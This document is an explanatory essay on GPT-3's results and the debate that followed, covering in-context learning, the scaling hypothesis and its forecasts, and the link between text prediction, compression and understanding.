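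GPT-3 failed most clearly on WiC and ANLI. It scored 49.4 percent on WiC, which is chance because the test has two possible answers, and rephrasing the prompt in several ways didn't help. ANLI has three possible answers, and its makers chose questions that earlier models got wrong. All seven smaller networks scored about 33 percent, which is chance, while GPT-3 got 36.8 and 34.0 percent in the first two rounds and 40.2 in the third. Both tests require comparing two pieces of text, and Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly because it reads only from left to right, whereas networks like BERT use the words on both sides of each word. All eight networks also failed to reverse the letters of a word.

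### Test questions in the training data

Training data taken from the web may include the answers to the tests used to evaluate a model. OpenAI tried to remove training text that overlapped with GPT-3's tests, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, OpenAI flagged every test question that shared a run of words with the training data (usually 13 words, fewer for tests with short questions) and compared GPT-3's score on the unflagged questions with its score on the full set.

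A quarter of the tests had more than half their questions flagged, but in most cases the score hardly changed. LAMBADA went from 86.4 to 86.0 percent and TriviaQA from 71.2 to 71.3. Many flags were false alarms. In three reading tests, over 90 percent of questions were flagged because the passage was on the web, but the team found no case in which the question and answer were there too. In the anagram tests, some matches were words such as "kayak", which reads the same in both directions.

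Two results remained doubtful. Almost half of the 273 Winograd schemas were in the training text in some form, and removing the flagged ones lowered GPT-3's score by 2.6 percent. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, the drop was 3 points. Brown and colleagues marked both scores with an asterisk and left out five tests that the training data contained almost in full. Comparing scores with and without the flagged questions can't rule out that the unflagged ones happened to be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. They thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were near zero and small networks, which memorise less, showed similar differences.

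### Limits the team acknowledged

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in GPT-3. Over long passages, the model repeated itself, lost coherence and contradicted itself. It was also trained on far more text than a person reads in a lifetime. It did poorly on questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge, and the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis soon published more examples of this kind of failure.

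Brown and colleagues suggested that some of these faults came from the training method. Next-token prediction gives important and unimportant tokens equal weight, and a model that learns only from text has no contact with the physical world. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and proposed adding human feedback, reinforcement learning and images. They concluded that very large language models may be an important ingredient of general language systems, a much weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis that others drew from their results.

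### Whether the examples teach the task

Brown and colleagues described two loops, which together they called meta-learning, or learning to learn. In the outer loop, pretraining adjusts the parameters on text in which small tasks often recur within one document, such as a column of sums or a list of corrected spellings. In the inner loop, the network reads a prompt, and its intermediate calculations adapt while the parameters stay fixed. Although the paper's title calls the models learners, a footnote explains that "meta-learning" covers both picking up a new task from scratch and recognising one from training. Brown and colleagues guessed that the balance varied by task, with translation plainly coming from pretraining and word scrambling more likely learned from the prompt.

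Branwen had fewer reservations, writing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3's attention had "learned to learn". He saw attention as a second, temporary set of parameters that depends on the prompt. He argued that plain prediction would produce this because, although a network can memorise a few tasks, web text contains so many slightly different ones that a general procedure for working out the task from context eventually predicts better and takes up less room. He supposed that GPT-2 was too small or had too little training to learn such a procedure. This is plausible, but he offered no experiment that would distinguish it from the alternative.

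The blogger and machine learning practitioner nostalgebraist (2020), who had been an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, offered the alternative in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, written within days of the release. The post called the model "just a bigger GPT-2" and complained that the GPT-3 paper gave little attention to learning as such. The paper had many charts of score against model size but only two of score against the number of examples. In the SuperGLUE chart, GPT-3's score rose with the first example and then, as nostalgebraist read it, stayed nearly flat.

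That reading is a little harsh. Brown and colleagues equated the gain from going from one example to eight with the gain BERT-Large got from fine-tuning on about 500,000 extra examples from related tasks. The criticism of the arithmetic tests is stronger. nostalgebraist argued that if GPT-3 had learned real addition from its training text, it should need very little help to recognize that a prompt calls for addition. If it needed the examples to work out what the plus sign meant, it would have to be a general reasoner about arbitrary formal systems, which would be astonishing and which nobody at OpenAI was claiming. In either case, it is hard to say how a fiftieth example would help the model after it had seen forty-nine.

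The paper's results mostly support this. On two-digit addition, GPT-3 scored 76.9 percent with no examples, 99.6 with one and 100 with fifty, so nearly all the benefit came from the first example. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse with fifty examples (55.5 percent) than with one (73.0). On three-digit addition, however, GPT-3's score rose from 65.5 percent with one example to about 80 with fifty, and a model that only had to identify the task should not have gained that much.

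Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, suggested a view of prompts that may explain this. A language model predicts how a text would continue, given the many people who might have written it. A good prompt therefore has to fit the continuation the user wants and rule out the ones they don't. On this view, fifty correct sums might help by making it less likely that the writer gets sums wrong.

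Their main claim was that examples locate a task the model has already learned, and they tested it by looking for prompts that worked without any. They used French-to-English translation and two models from OpenAI's paid service, which they took to be the versions with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The scores are in BLEU:

| Prompt | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples (rerun) | 15.9 | 18.7 |
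| OpenAI's format, 10 examples (rerun) | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the labels "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same labels, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The same labels, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence announcing a masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |
| OpenAI's format, 64 examples (as OpenAI published it) | 36.4 | 38.3 |

For the larger model, a prompt with only two labels and a colon did better than ten examples in OpenAI's format, and adding ten examples to the labels brought no improvement. A single example made the results worse, apparently because the model treated it as the start of a story and carried its content into the next translation. So OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do without examples. But Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun the 64-example prompt, and none of their own prompts came close to its published score.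 They also chose the least contentious task, since nobody thought a model could learn French from ten sentences.

A later test used sorting, a task that is easier to imagine GPT-3 learning from a prompt. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a researcher writing as janus reported that GPT-3 correctly sorted five whole numbers 28 percent of the time with a plain description, 50 percent with ten examples, and 76 percent with no examples but a prompt written like Python documentation. Since the best prompt didn't explain how to sort, GPT-3 must already have had the ability, and the ten examples only partly brought it out. nostalgebraist replied that even this ability might not be a real sorting procedure, but a blend of many partly memorized programming tutorials containing short lists.

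The sorting result weakens the best evidence for learning from scratch. Brown and colleagues had argued that GPT-3 must learn the scrambling tasks from the prompt, because it could hardly do them without examples and they were unlikely to have been in its training data. That argument is incomplete if a low zero-shot score can result from a badly worded prompt.

The experiment with invented words is stronger evidence that GPT-3 learned from the prompt. The team gave it definitions such as "to do a 'farduddle' means to jump up and down really fast", and it used each of five new words in a plausible sentence. It can only have got the meanings from the prompt. But writers very often use a word after reading its definition, so GPT-3 may have recognised the kind of task and learned only the content. nostalgebraist thought this experiment more remarkable than most of the others in the paper and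 was puzzled that the team had tried so few words. Even janus, whose sorting test supports the opposing view, thought GPT-3 capable of meta-learning, because continuing any long story requires picking up facts about its characters.

### Wrong labels and induction heads

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), by Min and colleagues, tried to separate recognition from learning by replacing the correct label in each example with a random one. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, accuracy barely fell across a dozen models, including GPT-3. It mattered more that the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. A model learning the task from those examples would have learned nonsense, so the result strongly favours recognition for familiar tasks.

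This finding does not extend to every model or task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels instead, labelling every positive review in the prompt "negative" and vice versa. Small models kept answering according to the ordinary meaning of the words. Large ones tended to follow the flipped examples, which they could not have done by recognising a familiar task and ignoring the labels. Unlike random labels, flipped labels follow a rule, and the larger models were able to learn it from the prompt.

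In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism inside the network. They studied attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If the text contains "Mrs Farduddle" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Farduddle" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers, because a head in an earlier layer must first record which token came before each token. The procedure also works on random strings, so it is a general way of using new information, much as Branwen's account requires.

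Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form in a short window early in training, when models also abruptly become better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small networks, disabling the heads removed much of that benefit. For large networks, the evidence was only that the two changes coincide. They measured the use of earlier text by how much the loss falls between the start of a passage and a later point, which covers more than doing a task from examples.

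In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 language models with another type, called function vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples show. Few-shot accuracy depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. This fits rather well with the idea of locating a task, because these heads condense the examples into a signal that the rest of the network acts on. But many of them began as induction heads earlier in training, so the more specialised mechanism seems to grow out of the general one.

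This evidence suggests that most of GPT-3's scores on familiar tasks reflect what it learned in pretraining, and that the examples indicate which part of that knowledge to use. Larger models can also learn a new rule from a prompt, at least a simple one. The difference between recognizing a task and learning a new one matters for the scaling hypothesis because recognition works only for tasks that resemble something in the training text, whereas a general intelligence would also have to handle tasks that don't.

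## The argument that scale alone would lead to general intelligence

Nobody had designed GPT-3 to pick up tasks from a prompt, and the ability had grown as the networks grew. Branwen took this as evidence for a much larger claim, the strong scaling hypothesis. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that once researchers have an architecture that they can enlarge and apply fairly uniformly, such as the Transformer, they need only train bigger networks on larger and more varied datasets. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because, at that scale, it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the data. Branwen compared this to the human brain, which looks much like an enlarged primate brain. He contrasted the strong hypothesis with a weak one, attributed to DeepMind, which holds that scale matters only once someone has found the right algorithms.

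### What people at OpenAI said

Branwen thought that OpenAI was betting on the strong version, and named Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, its vice-president for research, among the believers. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever in the summer of 2019 comparing neural networks to alchemy and saying that they will do amazing things if given the compute and the data. It also quotes him as saying that neural networks took so long to catch on because the field had the ideas but lacked the data, the compute and the conviction that combining them would work. Amodei later told *Nature*, for its feature *Robo-writers* (2021), that GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 "was unsurprising intellectually, but very, very surprising viscerally and emotionally".

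In *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, the journalist Karen Hao (2020) reported that OpenAI's employees voted every year on when they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, and that half bet on it coming within 15 years. Some researchers think AGI needs a new paradigm, while others think the necessary techniques already exist and only need scaling and assembling. Hao placed OpenAI almost entirely in the second camp.

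None of this implies that predicting text would be enough. The GPT-3 paper, which Sutskever and Amodei co-wrote, described pure prediction as likely to hit limits. Even Branwen imagined a much larger network, trained on video and robotics as well as text, serving as the backbone of an agent that plans and learns from reward. But he denied that building it would require any deep new idea.

### The premises and their support in 2020

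Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. The loss will keep falling as networks, data and compute grow.
2. A lower loss brings new abilities, including ones that nobody trained for.
3. Nothing suggests that these abilities will stop short of the human level.
4. The necessary scale is affordable.

The claim that loss would keep falling had the best support. Kaplan and colleagues had measured the trend on small networks, and GPT-3's loss was close to it. Branwen extrapolated the GPT-3 formula to 1,000 times as much compute, which lowers the predicted loss from 1.73 to about 1.24. The formula had no term for irreducible loss, but the trend had already held over a very wide range.

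His comparison with the previous step mixes units. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concludes that GPT-3 halved it, but the 3.3 is in bits and GPT-3's 1.73 is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was closer to 25 percent. The mistake weakens his case, because he asked what another 30 percent might bring if 50 percent had brought so much. By his formula, the next thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by a slightly larger proportion than the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

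There was some evidence that lower loss led to new abilities, mostly from the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. GPT-3 could do arithmetic and follow examples in ways GPT-2 could not, but nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen wrote that he didn't know what larger models would learn and that, as far as he knew, nobody else did either. In December 2020 he noted that almost no researcher would go on record about what a model with a trillion parameters would be able to do.

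The claim that abilities would reach the human level was conjecture. Branwen wrote that he had never been convinced solely by the argument that a perfect predictor of text would have to understand what the text is about. Other methods in computer science can solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe. Predicting text well enough might have required more text than exists, or an entirely different architecture for abstract thought. GPT-3 changed his mind, though it showed only that none of these obstacles had stopped progress up to 175 billion parameters.

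In a footnote, Branwen estimated how much compute it would take to reach human-level loss. From a few scattered comparisons, he guessed that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's. By the formula, halving it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion at 2020 prices. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would reach that size in 2027. If instead the cost of a given result halved every 16 months, the price would fall to about $1 billion in 2038. Branwen called the extrapolation irresponsible, and it is extremely sensitive to his guess about human loss. If he had put human loss at three-quarters of GPT-3's instead of half, the estimate would have been only about 400 times GPT-3's compute.

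### Why a larger network might generalise

Falling loss doesn't explain why larger networks should become more general, when they could simply memorise more. Branwen explains this by treating a large network as a huge collection of smaller models that share its parameters. Some of these sub-models store pieces of the training text, others use superficial patterns, and a few carry out a general procedure. Early in training, the sub-models that memorise do best because they are quick to learn and simple to represent.

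Addition is an example of how that can change. Branwen estimated that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up. Two-digit numbers can be added in 8,100 ways, so on his estimate a lookup table would take up less space than the method. For three-digit numbers there are 810,000 ways, and the table would take up more. Each extra digit makes the table a hundred times larger but barely enlarges the method. Text from the web contains sums of many lengths, so with enough examples and training, a sub-model that adds will predict better for its size than one that memorises. The network has to be big enough to hold the general method, and the data varied enough that memorising would take up more space.

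He added that the many sub-models that fit the data too closely tend to cancel out, leaving a bias toward simple solutions. This would explain why large networks overfit less than their size would suggest.

In 2020 nobody had shown that this happens in a language model, and Branwen described the question as heavily debated. Some of his better evidence came from video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. Large language models still retain memorised material, however. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) pointed out that they can recite obscure facts and strings of characters from the web, sometimes after seeing them once. He thought models had to be so large because demonstrations of thinking in the training data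 are entangled with knowledge. If so, a general procedure may develop alongside a vast memory without replacing much of it.

Branwen saw the same thing happening across deep learning. He called it "the blessings of scale", meaning that problems that seem to need clever designs in a small network disappear in a large one. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2* trained stably once each update drew on millions of examples. OpenAI also trained a program to control a robotic hand in millions of randomly varied simulations, and the program learned to adjust to whatever hand it was controlling. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the *Dota* team had kept waiting to hit a wall and never seemed to.

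The long list includes only successes and does not count the projects in which scaling produced disappointing results. The mathematics experiment that Henighan and colleagues published later that year fits poorly with the list, because size alone did not help networks extrapolate to harder problems.

### The overhang

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that the money for larger models was already available. By an overhang he meant that people have had the means to build a transformative system for some time without realising it, so when somebody finally builds one, it is much more capable than anyone expected. Jones worried that GPT-3 had revealed such a situation, and expected it to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months.

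He based his case on a comparison of budgets. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about as much again on capital investment, so they could easily afford a billion dollars for a model a hundred times larger. Computing could also get cheaper without new technology. The $5 million estimate works out at roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, while the lower limit, based on the cheapest suitable graphics cards, was about $25.

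Jones then considered the obstacles to further scaling. The scaling formulas were expected to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the compute used to train GPT-3. A model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would need some 10 trillion tokens of text, which he thought books and the web could supply. Connecting half a million processors would be much harder than connecting 500, and several companies scaling up at once could use up the supply of chips. He also thought competition might drive profits towards zero, because a trained model has no patent protection. He thought none of this was likely to stop a determined company. But growth would probably slow to the pace of ordinary hardware improvement if a model a thousand times larger could not obviously compete with people across much of the economy.

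*The Scaling Hypothesis* makes a similar argument over a longer period. Branwen estimated that scaling to trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million, much less than a particle accelerator or a fusion reactor. He thought the world could have afforded a GPT-3 decades earlier if anyone had wanted one. As an example, he cites Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, who tried out a neural network as a graduate student in about 1981. It ran overnight and then for another day without finding a solution, so he and his fellow students went back to hand-built systems. Branwen estimated that their whole experiment would have taken less than a millisecond on a 2020 graphics processor.

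The story shows how a shortage of compute can make a sound method look like a failure, but it can't establish that the methods of 2020 were failing for lack of compute.

### A close reader's objection

The most probing reply of the period is nostalgebraist's unfinished draft *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He wrote it in July 2021 and published it that November, with notes marking some claims he no longer held. By then he had been running a Tumblr bot on successively larger models and had read tens of thousands of passages they generated.

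Nostalgebraist grants most of the argument. He agrees that the loss will keep falling, that it might fall all the way to the irreducible entropy of text, and that a model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. He disputes that models get smarter fast enough for this to matter. The abilities people care about might emerge only with the last tiny reduction in loss, which would take far more compute than is feasible. Enthusiasts answered that GPT-3 was already meaningfully smarter than GPT-2, so he examines the evidence for that and finds it poor.

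One problem with the argument was that scores on prompted tests exaggerate how much ability grows with size, because larger models also get better at working out from the prompt which task is meant. A little training on the task avoids this problem by rewarding the model for using its ability, as food at the end of a maze rewards a mouse for using what it knows. Researchers had trained BERT-Large this way, and on most tasks it did about as well as GPT-3 did from a prompt, with one five-hundredth of the parameters. So either GPT-3 could do far more than it did when prompted, or its extra size had improved it very little.

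He also tried a different version of the question about presidents that Henighan and colleagues had used to show stages of learning. He gave the models a list of presidents with their dates in office, rather than asking who the second president was, and looked at their predictions for each next name. Small versions of GPT-2 rarely ranked the right name first, but it was often among their ten most likely guesses. Knowledge that had seemed to appear at around 3 billion parameters was partly present in much smaller models.

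This led to his own account of what scale does. Cross-entropy loss penalizes a model most for its worst predictions, so extra capacity goes first to whatever it does worst. A fairly small model therefore becomes passable at nearly everything, and larger ones perform the same skills more reliably. In one passage he quotes, GPT-3 recites an encyclopedia article about a Harry Potter film, invents a plot in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital, and ends with a bland film review. He thought larger models wrote for longer before failing like this, but that their failures were just as senseless.

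The criticism of prompted tests is strong, and the experiments with reworded prompts and random labels support it. But a test that fails to show what a model can do is also poor evidence that the model can't reason. The two sections in which nostalgebraist meant to rebut the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2 consist only of notes. Few people had read more samples than he had, but his view of reasoning still rests mainly on his impression of them.

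janus, who counted as an enthusiast, replied in the comments that making a model more reliable can amount to giving it a new ability. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it:

| Chance that each token is acceptable | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A steady reduction in errors would then look like a sudden jump from useless to dependable. This seems the best answer to the claim that scale only removes noise, since noise ruins long chains of reasoning. nostalgebraist said he hadn't thought of this argument, but pointed out that ordinary writing is also a long chain of tokens and yet improves smoothly, partly because a slightly odd word choice rarely ruins the text. The jump should appear only in tasks whose success rate per step crosses the critical range at the model sizes people are building.

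He had two further reasons for doubting that abstract reasoning would follow. He wrote that his own thinking felt like a babbler producing fluent monologue and a critic rejecting most of it. GPT-3 resembled only the babbler. Every token it produced became part of the text it had to continue, so it could detect a bad argument only after committing to it. He also suspected that Transformers are very good at compressed memorisation. A file-compression program can shrink a textbook of advanced mathematics without understanding the subject, and a model might likewise use simple regularities to store reasoning it couldn't have produced. If he was right, memorisation stays efficient for much longer than Branwen's comparison with a lookup table suggests, and models might learn general procedures only at a scale nobody could reach.

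janus agreed that a model's inability to take back a mistake was a serious weakness, but expected people to get around it by building larger systems with the model inside.

### How the forecasts turned out

Jones's forecast was the first to fail. Nine months after his post, nobody had announced a model trained with anything close to a hundred times GPT-3's compute, and Jones called the post "shrill" and said events had fallen well short of his fears.

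Branwen correctly predicted that other organisations would be slow to follow OpenAI. He doubted that many would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, and in late October 2020 he could still find no comparable model above 17 billion parameters. He wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain had the hardware and the money but lacked the courage of their convictions, and would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. Within two years, however, both laboratories were giving priority to scale and several organisations had built their own GPT-3s, according to his follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022). State-backed laboratories in China had also joined in. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* notes that the government-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab contributed to the language model PanGu-alpha.

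In 2025 he added an answer, "Roughly, yes", to his question of whether GPT-3 would set off an arms race. By his own later account, though, the big companies panicked over ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, and not over the scaling curves.

The follow-up essay made forecasts for the next two years, and Branwen later graded many of them:

| Forecast in May 2022 | Branwen's later verdict |
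|---|---|
| Big companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | His most important error |
| Someone will get around to generating music | Right: the companies Suno and Udio did |
| Neural networks will take over prediction from tables of data | Largely right, though specialists disagree |
| The largest vision models will resist images altered to fool them | Not yet proven |
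| Models will keep learning while in use | Research supports it, but nobody uses it in practice |
| A larger version of Gato, DeepMind's single network for many tasks, may generalise remarkably | Unknown: DeepMind turned to building a rival to ChatGPT |

The author gave these grades to his own forecasts and left some ungraded, including his forecast that larger models would bring no major progress in self-driving cars.

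He also named mathematics as a possible surprise, since language models that could write code and reason in written steps, combined with search and more compute, might bring automated theorem proving close to a sudden transition. A year earlier, nostalgebraist had predicted almost the opposite, writing that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". He expected them to automate routine language work and more often sound as if they were reasoning, but to stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other skills, and he thought little would come of it.

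He was wrong on this point, as AI systems built on language models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades. His safer forecast was that GPT-4 would still bring Dumbledore back to life, only less often. A single example would be enough to make that true, so little can be learned from it.

Some researchers still defend versions of his middle position. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that language models extrapolate from what they learned in training, guided by the prompt, and that more training will not extend this ability without limit. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) tested models on very simple artificial languages drawn at random, so that none could have appeared in the training text. All the models predicted the next token worse than n-gram models, which only count short sequences.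 This is good evidence that the models of the time depended on familiar material, but it predates the mathematical results of 2026.

nostalgebraist's point about the babbler and the critic has held up better than his forecast. Reasoning models released since 2024 are first trained to predict text, then trained further with rewards for correct answers. During this second stage, they learn to check their own steps and abandon approaches that aren't working.

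## The argument that predicting text well requires understanding

nostalgebraist had compared language models to a file-compression program, which can shrink a mathematics textbook without understanding any mathematics. Supporters of scaling often draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. They argue that predicting text and compressing it are one task, and that nothing can do that task well enough without understanding what the text is about. The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical result. The claim about understanding is much harder to establish.

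### How a predictor shortens a file

Lossless compression turns a text into a shorter string of bits from which a program can recover the original exactly. It works by giving short codes to likely texts and long codes to unlikely ones. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved a limit on this, the source coding theorem. No code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source,

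H = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the true probability of text x. A text with a probability of 1/8 should ideally take 3 bits, since 2³ = 8.

Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, gets within two bits of the limit. It assigns each possible text its own stretch of the line between 0 and 1, as long as the text is probable, and stores a binary number from that stretch. Take a text of three tokens to which a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The encoder divides the line among all possible first tokens and keeps the part that belongs to the true one. It then divides that part among the possible second tokens, and so on:

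| Token | Probability | Stretch of the line | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.575 to 0.5875 | 0.0125 |

(The order in which the program lists the tokens affects the positions but not the widths.) Every binary fraction that starts 0.1001010 lies inside the last stretch, and no shorter string of bits guarantees that, so the encoder stores 1001010. The decoder runs the same model. The number falls between 0.5 and 1, which identifies the first token. The decoder then uses the model to compute the probabilities of the second token and continues in the same way.

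The code is 7 bits long. The ideal length is −log₂ 0.0125, or 6.32 bits, which is the sum of the model's losses on the three tokens (1 + 2 + 3.32). Rounding adds at most two bits to a whole text, so the file size for a book-length text is effectively the model's total loss. A model with the wrong probabilities produces a file that is longer by the amount its loss exceeds the entropy. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) therefore describes the ordinary training of language models as training for maximum compression.

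### From a compressor back to a predictor

The same paper also turns a compressor into a predictor. The method adds each candidate for the next symbol to the text and compresses the result. A candidate that adds k bits to the compressed file gets a probability proportional to 2^(−k). Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a standard compression program, in this way to complete photographs from the left half of each row of pixels. Its completions were much noisier than those of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind.

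In October 2026 the cryptographers Mazor, Morgan and Pass explained why this direction works less well, in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. They consider compressors that preserve order, such as arithmetic coding, where a text that comes earlier in dictionary order also gets an earlier code. They prove that any efficient next-token predictor yields an efficient order-preserving compressor at most two bits further from the ideal, and that any such compressor yields a predictor no further from the ideal than the compressor is.

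For compressors in general, the equivalence between compression and prediction fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist. For example, each text might consist of a random key scrambled by such a function, followed by the key itself. A compressor that reads the whole text can store only the key, because the decoder can redo the scrambling. A predictor reads from left to right, so it has to guess the key from its scrambled version, which it can't feasibly do.

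The argument about language models requires only that a good predictor can be turned into a good compressor, which is always true. Compression and prediction are still not the same thing, because an ideal compressor can predict very badly.

### From compression to intelligence

The link between prediction and intelligence goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal predictor in 1964. It averages the predictions of every program that could serve as a predictor, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any ℓ-bit program by at most ℓ bits. If a 10,000-bit program captures the regularities in some source of data, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 10,000 bits more than that program, however long the data are. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that the predictor in effect gives higher probability to continuations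 that keep down the Kolmogorov complexity of the whole string, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

In this precise sense, finding the shortest description of some data amounts to finding the rules behind them. But no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Solomonoff's predictor can only be approximated, and the theory does not guarantee that any particular practical method comes close.

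Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, applied the idea to text. According to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026), he proposed in 1999 that accurate prediction of the next character should be the litmus test of AI, arguing that better prediction requires understanding what the text means. The Hutter Prize followed in 2006, according to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026). Marcus Hutter, later a co-author of Delétang's, set up the prize to reward programs that compress Wikipedia losslessly.

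Ilya Sutskever adapted the argument to pretraining in *An Observation on Generalization*, a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023. He wanted to explain why training on unlabelled data should help with a task that isn't part of that training. Suppose someone compresses a huge unlabelled dataset together with a small dataset for the task. An ideal compressor would use any pattern the two share, so the joint file would be smaller than the two separate files combined, and the difference in size would measure how much the datasets have in common. Sutskever treated a large neural network as a practical stand-in for the ideal compressor, since training searches through the many small programs that its parameters can represent. The analogy is suggestive, but the mathematical argument applies only to the ideal compressor.

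### The last fractions of a bit

*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls its own version the pretraining thesis. People's writing depends on logic, on cause and effect, and on the fact that objects continue to exist when nobody is looking at them. A model trained to predict that writing first picks up whatever is easy. Once it has, the errors that remain are the ones that take reasoning to avoid. Branwen illustrates this with rough figures, based on watching small networks that predict one character at a time:

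| Loss (bits per character) | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and where spaces fall |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences in a row that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Branwen's figure for a person |

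His main example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each, so its loss on the pronoun is one bit. A model that makes the connection has almost no loss there. The sentence has 73 characters, so the difference is 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character. A wrong pronoun that any reader would notice at once therefore barely affects the average loss.

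Most such tests of understanding come up less than once a sentence. If a passage of 3,000 characters contains a single point where the reader has to remember that somebody has died, a model that guesses at random there adds only 0.0003 bits per character to its loss. Branwen concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because they contain most of what people call intelligence. Collobert and colleagues made a similar point in 2011, in a passage that Branwen quotes. They asked whether a network could learn grammar and "the nature of the world" from the 0.2 bits per character that separated people from programs that count short sequences.

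The argument is hard to fault as an account of perfect prediction. *quick thoughts on language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a perfect predictor would have to model the thoughts behind a person's words, which is far more than a person can do. The post adds that it isn't clear whether scaling current methods gets anywhere near perfect prediction. Some critics reject even the claim about a perfect predictor, and compare a text predictor to an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable without learning what the messages refer to.

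The pronoun example shows why the gap matters. If a failure of reasoning raises the loss by only 0.0003 bits per character, training puts almost no pressure on the model to correct it. The model can also reduce its loss by learning rare surnames, stock phrases and the wording of website footers. Branwen's reasons for doubt included the possibility that a model might use all its training to absorb "more and more literal data and facts" without ever learning to think. GPT-3's performance overcame his doubts, but that is a different kind of evidence and doesn't fix the flaw in the argument.

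So the thesis also requires that models exhaust the easy ways to reduce prediction error before they run out of compute. They clearly do for spelling and grammar, but this is much less certain for facts, because the web contains an enormous number of facts that each appear only a few times.

### People as the yardstick

Branwen's figure for human prediction, 0.7 bits per character, gives the thesis a target. He asks how anyone could deny that a model truly understands if it got below that level and predicted every string as well as a person could. GPT-3's loss was 1.73 nats per token, or about 2.5 bits per token (1.73 × 1.44), compared with 3.3 bits per token for GPT-2.

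Dividing bits per token by the average number of characters in a token gives bits per character. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, a post by researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and elsewhere, gives an average of 4.5 characters per token for a collection of web text like GPT-2's. The post also cites Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character, which he got by having people guess the next letter of a book.

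| Predictor | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's range, from human guesses | 2.7 to 5.9 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Branwen's figure for a person | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2 | 3.3 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3 | 2.5 | 0.55 |

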